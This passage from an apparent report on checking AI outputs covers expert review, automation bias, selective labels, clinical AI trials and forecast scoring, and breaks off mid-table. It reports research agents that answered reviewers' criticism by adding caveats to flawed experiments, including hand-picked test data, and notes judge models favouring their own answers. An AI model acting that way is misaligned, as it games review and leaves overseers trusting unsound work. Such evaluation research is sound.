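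Tallam also recommends asking why reviewers disagreed before resolving the disagreement. If one of them overlooked a date, the clinic can correct the verdict. If the written question left something out, the clinic has to change the question and recheck earlier letters. If the reviewers weigh speed against caution differently, the clinic's management should decide, since that is a policy matter.

Published papers often omit basic details of how people assessed AI outputs. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences in which people had assessed long texts written by AI. Only 46% of the papers reported how far the assessors agreed, and about 30% described how disagreements were resolved. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three assessors and 170 outputs, and no paper included a calculation of how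 many outputs it needed. A missing agreement figure isn't a fault if, for instance, the assessors settled every case by discussion. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a topic, so their figures probably understate the problem.

An earlier survey, *LongEval* (2023), found that 12 of 44 papers on summarising long texts reported agreement between annotators. Reporting may have improved since then, although the two samples cover different kinds of work. Gaps in reporting matter more now that researchers use human assessments to test judge models, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement among the papers that did so. A judge model's published accuracy may therefore depend on human labels of unreported reliability.

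### Blind comparison across 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes more of these precautions than most. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, who had 14 years' experience on average. Each task is based on real work and consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished product. A typical task takes a professional several hours.

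For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly up to then, so current models would probably do considerably better.

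The blinding was imperfect. The team removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Experts could have recognized AI outputs from these signs and let a prejudice for or against AI affect their judgments.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value *H* of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. For two experts grading the same result:

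agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

On average, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two graders who ignored the work and guessed with the same habits would score at least 50% on this measure. Measured from 50%, the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement with each other. It did worse when grading work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for experts.

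A single expert's verdict can be noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 results that had lost to the human version, and in 23% of the ratings the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29%, the expert called the result bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In most of the rest, the expert found the result usable but weaker than the human version. A win rate counts all these losses equally, but the clinic would care mainly about the catastrophic ones.

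GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, private data or conversation with other people, and its prompts supply the context a worker would normally have to find. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark therefore covers the part of professional work that is easiest to specify. Experts may disagree more on the rest, and models may do worse.

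### Authors who marked the agents' answers to their own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave up blinding to get reviewers who knew the research questions better than almost anyone. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

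The agents did all the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce their results. Both papers might well have passed a rule-based check that the code ran and gave the reported numbers. The original authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper on that question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on that question with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same weaknesses appeared.

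AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults. Each agent could send its drafts to a separate reviewing model, which never recommended acceptance. But the reviewing model listed the fatal problems, such as hand-picked test data, among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The human experts found much the same faults and were clearer about which ones were fatal. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one or simply rejected everything.

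Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, the rejections are more convincing than scores alone would be, because the objections are specific and the team published the reviews so that other experts can judge them.

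### Experts can agree and be wrong

NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees decide on the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them, so 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

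When agreement is this low, one expert's verdict is weak evidence about a borderline paper. Even high agreement would not prove that the verdicts were right because, as Tallam points out, five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree perfectly. For example, two rheumatologists who learned the same guideline, which has since gone out of date, will have a high kappa even when they both wrongly approve the treatment it recommends.

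People report how often experts agree because they can measure it without knowing the right answer. Checking whether the experts are correct requires evidence from outside the panel, so the clinic should ask its experts, as well as its judge model, to cite a page in the chart or a passage in the current guideline where one exists.

### Automation bias

The expert usually reads the model's answer first. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. A rheumatologist who signs the false statement about methotrexate makes an error of commission. One who forgets about tuberculosis because the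 letter doesn't mention it makes an error of omission, which is probably harder to notice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of the effect. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 physicians enrolled, all took a course on using language models and judging their output, and blinded assessors marked their answers. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the results. Each physician worked on six cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

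If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. AI-Rx reports an overall reduction of 14 points, although the two means differ by 11.6; the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. The newsletter also concludes that education can't solve the problem. The trial doesn't establish that, because every physician had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

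Both groups had AI advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice instead of following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that helps to separate the two effects. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated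 and wrong unusually often, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital. It could be larger because users have fewer reasons to doubt a system that is rarely wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. Researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from physicians' notes which of them had received a chatbot's assessment, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a wrong assessment, since the test compared notes in general and didn't plant any errors.

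Automation bias also affects the labels used to test models. Tallam describes a study, presented at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions with or without a model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made the workers more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. The same model then scored higher when tested against those labels. If the clinic's experts correct the judge model's verdicts instead of writing their own, the judge model's measured error rate will be too low for the same reason. Models trained on human approval can also become more convincing without becoming more correct.

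### How much can reviewers read?

Expert review is expensive. Huyen notes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that anyone can reject a gibberish book summary, but checking a coherent one may require reading the book. In GDPval, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361. An expert grading the work for the first time took 109 minutes, more than a quarter as long, at a cost of $86.

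Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this does to the savings from AI. An expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for review time, *H* for the human's time and *w* for the chance that the model's work is good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

They used the share of comparisons that the model won as an estimate of *w*:

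| Model | Chance the work is good enough | Speed-up if nobody reviews | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 took less than five minutes per task, so review and redoing account for nearly all the time in the last column. If less than about 27% of a model's results are good enough, using it adds more time than it saves. Even a perfect model would speed up the work only about 3.6 times if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because an expert can often repair a result instead of starting again. But it also assumes that review catches every bad result, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

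Companies under pressure to speed up can respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

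The company's total volume rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If the percentages and the volumes refer to the same periods, for every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers weren't doing less work, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Approvals without comment also grew in number. A company can have a person approve a change that nobody has read closely, which matters where a law requires human oversight.

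He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers worked well. But these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, which can take years to cause trouble. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies might see smaller gains in output and less strain on review.

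Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. For the group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

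Expert review is tedious and time-consuming when errors are rare. Of the 875 letters the clinic's judge model accepted, 20 are bad. A rheumatologist who spends ten minutes on each letter and catches 70% of the errors will work for 146 hours to find 14, or more than ten hours per error found. She will typically approve dozens of good letters before reaching a bad one, and her attention will probably lapse at times.

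### Making review catch more

Narrow questions can strengthen expert review, as the earlier comparison of yes-or-no questions with broad scales suggests. A rheumatologist could confirm the dates of methotrexate treatment and look for new risks since the last visit, while a program checks the codes and totals. But a checklist may limit the expert to work that a judge model could do faster, so at least one question should stay open, such as "What is missing?"

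Easy access to the source should also help, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify. The clinic could show each claim in the letter beside the chart entry that supports it, which makes commission errors easier to catch. But the agent shouldn't choose the entries, because it could leave out the note about nausea. To catch an omission, the expert needs the whole chart. The model's explanation is less promising, since the same review reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

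Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a different remedy. Physicians see figures for the model's usual accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in the current case. The colours can direct attention to doubtful cases only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the probabilities that judge models attach to their verdicts are often no lower for wrong verdicts. A green signal on a wrong answer could make physicians more likely to accept it.

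Experts who answer before they see the model's output can't be anchored by it, but for a whole task this means doing the work twice. Based on GDPval's averages, that adds 404 minutes per task on top of the review. The clinic has time to do this for one decisive question per letter, or for a small sample of complete cases.

*Planted errors* are deliberate mistakes that an organisation mixes into the reviewers' normal work. The physicians' trial used them to measure automation bias, and the clinic can do the same with its own staff. If it adds 44 letters with known faults to the 875, the rheumatologist has about 5% more to read and sees a faulty letter roughly every 14 letters instead of every 44. The share of planted errors she misses is an estimate of her false pass rate, and its precision depends on the number planted. The more frequent errors may also keep her alert, but none of these studies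 tested that.

The planted faults have to resemble the agent's real ones. A wrong drug name is easier to spot than a missing remark about a relative's illness, so a clinic that plants only wrong drug names will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real faults. The clinic also needs a reliable list of the letters with planted faults, hidden from the reviewers, so that it can stop those letters before they reach the insurer.

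## Evidence from later outcomes

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch faults someone already knows about. They can't show whether the new drug will protect the patient's joints, which nobody will know for months.

Many high-stakes outputs involve predictions that can be checked against later outcomes. A lending decision depends on a prediction about repayment, a diagnosis implies how an illness will develop, and an insurer that refuses to cover a treatment assumes that the patient can do without it. Outcome evidence arrives late, sometimes after the organisation has replaced the model, and in some cases it never arrives. Acting on an output can also change the outcome, as can many unrelated causes.

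### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a lender uses a model to choose among 1,000 applicants. It approves 700, and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. The other 300 never got a loan, so nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. If none would have, the default rate with everyone approved would be 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%. If all 300 would have, it would be 335 out of 1,000, or 33.5%. With *s* for the share approved, *d* for their default rate and *u* for the unknown rate among the refused:

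default rate if all were approved = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always 1 − *s* wide, which is 30 percentage points here. Even a million applicants in the same proportions would not narrow it. The lender can count its bad approvals but can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Even if the model turned away 200 such people, the lender would still see only the 5%.

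Sometimes a decision determines whether the outcome of a case is ever observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, where a label is the recorded right answer for a case. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a well-known example, bail, in 2018. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for the cases that staff decide to pursue.

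Medical researchers had met a closely related problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces *verification bias* to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test that shows whether a diagnosis was right, and the first result affects who gets it. Here is an invented case in which a model reads scans for cancer and a biopsy gives the definitive answer:

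| | Model flags the scan | Model clears the scan | Cleared patients who get a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Has no cancer | 90 | 810 | 81 |

Doctors biopsy every patient the model flags and a tenth of the others. Of the biopsied patients, 82 have cancer, and the model missed two of them, or 2.4%. Among all patients, it missed 20 of the 100 with cancer, or 20%. The biopsy results therefore understate the model's miss rate, and they overstate its false alarm rate. The model flagged 90 of the 171 biopsied patients without cancer, or 53%, but only 10% of all patients without cancer.

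If doctors biopsy a random tenth of the cleared patients, multiplying the number of cancers they find by ten estimates the total among all cleared patients. But doctors usually choose the patients who worry them, and those patients are more likely to have cancer than the rest, so multiplying by ten would overestimate the total.

Analysts often estimate how refused applicants would have turned out by looking at approved applicants who look the same on paper. This fails when the person deciding knew something that isn't in the file, for instance that an applicant was about to lose his job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for the case where a judge has such extra information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that some people look so risky that everyone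 refuses them, so there are no similar approved people to compare them with.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones and at most four times as often, the overall default rate lies between 5% and 9.5%. But the limit of four times is a guess, and the lender can't confirm it from its own data.

### Random approval and random follow-up

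The lender could replace the guess with evidence by approving a random sample of the refused applicants. Suppose it lends to 60 of the 300 and 12 default. Its best estimate of the refused group's default rate is then 20%, which makes the overall rate 9.5%. With only 60 loans, the refused group's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. The overall rate could then be from about 7% to 13%, which is still a far narrower range than the 3.5% to 33.5% possible without the sample.

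Learning this leaves the lender with about 12 bad loans, and it can also harm the borrowers, because a default can ruin someone's credit. In other fields the harm would be too great. A court can't release defendants it considers dangerous to find out whether it was right, and a doctor can't give a patient a drug she believes will harm him. Randomising is easiest to defend when the decision maker doesn't know which option is better. A lender could therefore randomise only among applicants close to its cut-off, although it would then learn little about those far below it.

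Random follow-up raises fewer objections because it changes who gets checked without changing the decision. The clinic could phone a random sample of its patients, including those who never complained. Some patients won't answer, and doctors can't always use the definitive test on people who seem healthy, because a test such as a biopsy can cause harm.

A third option is to use existing differences in how strict decision-makers are. If a bank assigns applications to its loan officers more or less at random, the lenient officers approve people whom the strict ones would refuse. Those loans provide some of the missing outcomes without an experiment, but not for applicants whom even the most lenient officer would refuse.

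### When acting on an output changes the outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 40 of them would do so if nobody intervened. Nurses phone all 100 and prevent half of the returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model seems to have been right 20% of the time instead of 40%, and it would seem even less accurate if the nurses had prevented more returns.

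The effect can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a lender charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, the larger payments will cause some of them to default, and the model will appear to have predicted those defaults.

To separate the prediction from its effects, an organisation needs comparable cases in which the model produced an output and nobody acted on it. These cases also help when an outcome has many causes. A patient may recover because of good advice, in spite of bad advice or because the illness was mild. One recovery is almost no evidence about the advice, but a difference in recovery rates between two large, randomly chosen groups can be useful evidence if the advice was followed in only one of them.

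### AI Consult in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officers' notes during each visit and showed green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice.

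Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The tool ran in *shadow mode* for the other half, recording alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

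Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The true figure for the group with the tool could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all the patients who didn't answer were feeling better, to 63%, if none of them were. Both extremes are implausible, but too many answers are missing to reliably detect a difference of half a percentage point.

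The physicians' ratings also seem to measure something quite different from how patients feel. The reported reductions imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet over 95% of the patients who answered said they felt better. Most illnesses in primary care pass by themselves, and some of the errors, such as a missing follow-up plan, may matter only months later or not at all.

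The physicians rated only the notes and never saw the patients. The tool prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues', so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Agreement between the physicians was also low, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, though the raters didn't know the study's purpose.

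A later trial followed patients much more thoroughly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, as experts rated it | 16% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with the tool |
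| Treatment, as experts rated it | 13% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Patients lost to follow-up | About 60% | About 1% |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment probably reversed the result partly because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The adjusted result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large harm but doesn't establish a benefit, though a worthwhile one remains possible.

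The trial couldn't settle the matter because bad outcomes were rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in some rate from *p* to *r* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

patients per group = 7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)) / (*p* − *r*)²

Death or hospitalisation occurred in 0.4% of patients without the tool and 0.3% with it. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 55,000 patients per group, which is consistent with the estimate of over 100,000 in total that Agweyu and colleagues cite. About 750 visits per group would be enough to detect the fall in treatment errors that the physicians reported in 2025. Both sample sizes are somewhat too low because they don't account for similarities between patients of the same officer. Still, the difference between them explains why far more studies measure expert ratings than deaths.

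A good output also may not lead to a good outcome if people don't act on it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in only about 20% and ignored it in 23%. A better model might change little if officers keep ignoring its advice. The delay was also a drawback, because by the time the results appeared, GPT-4o was far behind the best models.

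Individual successes are weak evidence, even when a specialist has confirmed them. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer who credits the tool with prompting her to listen to an infant's heart, where she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. But the alert led to the referral that produced this confirmation. If the tool had missed the defect, the child would probably have gone home and nobody would have recorded an error.

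Shadow mode makes the comparison possible but raises an ethical problem. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had silently recorded several red alerts. Withholding the tool from half the officers was reasonable because nobody knew then whether it helped, but keeping alerts hidden becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows.

### Early substitutes for the outcome

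Organisations that can't wait for the outcome often count events that happen sooner, such as appeals, complaints, hospital readmissions or decisions that staff later reverse. These events are easy to record, but each one depends on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it.

Suppose an insurer's AI system refuses 1,000 requests, 50 patients appeal and the insurer reverses 40 of those refusals. The 80% reversal rate among appeals is probably too high an estimate of the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Dividing the 40 reversals by all 1,000 refusals gives 4%, which is probably too low because many patients give up without appealing. As with the lender's 300 refused applicants, the insurer doesn't learn whether the other 950 refusals were correct. Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals, because patients don't appeal when they get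 what they asked for.

Complaints reveal even fewer errors. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten weeks of the 2025 study, while the physicians' ratings imply that thousands of visits involved treatment errors. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a 2024 review, reports of harm from medical devices are often sporadic, and the researchers expected especially few reports of indirect harm from AI. For example, a patient may never learn that her diagnosis came late because a model ranked her scan as low priority.

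A substitute measure can even make worse care look better. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A clinic that rewarded its staff for keeping patients from going elsewhere might therefore encourage needless prescriptions. Readmission rates can also make poor care look better, because a patient who dies at home or goes to another hospital doesn't come back.

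A substitute measure can also stop tracking the outcome when an AI system is introduced. If a model writes friendlier refusal letters, fewer people may appeal even though the decisions are no better. Substitutes are more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out, so a sudden rise in successful appeals is a good reason to investigate, but a low number of appeals isn't much reassurance.

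### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are simpler in one respect, because the forecaster states in advance what would count as being right. A common measure is the *Brier score*. If a system gives an event a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the real chance of the event is *q*, the average score over many such events is:

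expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. No forecaster can remove it, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it considers right.

A single outcome is very weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. With many forecasts, reviewers can check *calibration*, which is whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

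Missing outcomes can also distort these scores. Suppose two systems estimate the probability that each of 100 events will happen within two years. Thirty of the events will happen, 15 of them in the first year. After one year, only the questions about those 15 events have an answer, and every answer is yes. A system that gives every event a 90% probability has a nearly perfect score of 0.01, while one that gives every event 30% has a poor score of 0.49. After two years, the first system's score is 0.57 and the second's is 0.21. The fair method is to score a batch of questions only after every deadline in it has passed.

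Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing a model on past events. But the answers may be in its training data, as happened with the coding tasks in SWE-bench, so the model could reproduce a known election result, for example, instead of forecasting it.

Before any outcome is known, a program can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other. If a system gives a 40% chance that a patient will stop taking a new drug within six months and a 30% chance that she will stop within a year, at least one number is wrong. A more demanding check uses conditional forecasts. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that her insurer will approve the drug, an 80% chance that she will improve if the insurer approves it and a 30% chance that she will improve if it doesn't. Her overall chance of improving must be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. If the system gives a different answer when someone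 asks for that chance directly, its forecasts contradict each other.

A consistency check requires a few extra model calls and takes seconds. Like the balance check in bookkeeping, it can prove that something is wrong but not that the forecasts are right.

### Medical devices after approval

Few makers of medical AI have measured what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. In three of these, the main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes.

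The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and on automated searches of the medical literature, so it probably missed some trials. But its result is consistent with an earlier count. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that six of 691 devices reported data from randomised trials and three reported patient outcomes.

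One reason is that most of these devices reached the market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but no proof that patients benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in more than half of US hospitals, as an example of what can go wrong. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

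Plans to measure performance after approval are also uncommon. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a scoping review in which only 9.0% of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective post-market study. The share of devices being monitored may be higher, because this figure covers only public documents. Manufacturers may have started other studies later, and the FDA also receives reports of harm, some in confidence.

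The FDA has asked for advice on the problem twice but hasn't settled on new rules. In September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect when it drifts (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. More than 500 comments had come in by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

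Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment and randomised studies among the paper's options for testing a device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. A good argument for this is that no test before release can cover everything users might ask a general-purpose model. But this approach protects patients only if manufacturers collect data on outcomes, including those of patients for whom the device raised no alarm.

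## Deciding which kind of check a requirement allows

Patient outcomes take months to appear and expert review is expensive, so an organisation will want to use the quickest and cheapest check that can show whether a requirement is met. Someone has to choose that check, and the wording often doesn't make the choice obvious, because a single sentence can contain several requirements of different kinds.

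*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material, meaning important enough to matter to the client, takes judgement. If the firm leaves that decision to a program, the program may accept every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Using a judge model to check the deadline would mean paying for a model call when a program could compare the dates.

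Rhodes calls the first mistake *over-claiming*, because it claims too much for fixed checks, and the second *under-claiming*. Under-claiming raises the bill, which someone can notice. Over-claiming is more dangerous because its verdicts look like any others, and nobody escalates a requirement that a program seems to have settled.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts. A *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content when a court applies it to what somebody did. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), rules typically cost more to create than standards but tend to cost less to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them afterwards.

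Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when people will apply it often. An AI agent may apply the same requirement thousands of times a day, which strengthens the case for turning standards into rules. But a rule can cover too much or too little. Suppose the insurer replaced the standard "an adequate trial of methotrexate" with a rule that a pharmacy must have dispensed three months' supply. A program could check that in milliseconds, but the rule would exclude a patient who had to stop after five weeks because of nausea, and include one who collected the tablets and never took them.

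### Can a model sort the requirements?

The clinic might have a few dozen requirements, which a person could sort in an afternoon. Rhodes focuses on agents that face far more. The US Code of Federal Regulations contains over a million binding restrictions, and thousands can apply to a single firm. An obvious shortcut is to ask a model which requirements a program can check on its own.

Rhodes asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each of 832 requirements without interpretation, and didn't allow them to hedge. Of these requirements, 200 were clear cases, such as instructions designed so that a program can verify them. Another 231 came from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, 73 came from a deployed credit agent's rules, and 328 were synthetic. Including repeat runs with different wordings, there were about 22,000 labels.

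On the clear cases, kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99. On the regulatory text it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Part of the fall reflects how differently the models used the labels, since Llama called 145 of the 231 requirements checkable and GPT-4o only 41. Their errors also went in opposite directions:

| Model | Over-claiming on regulatory text | Under-claiming on regulatory text | Over-claiming on the credit agent's rules |
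|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
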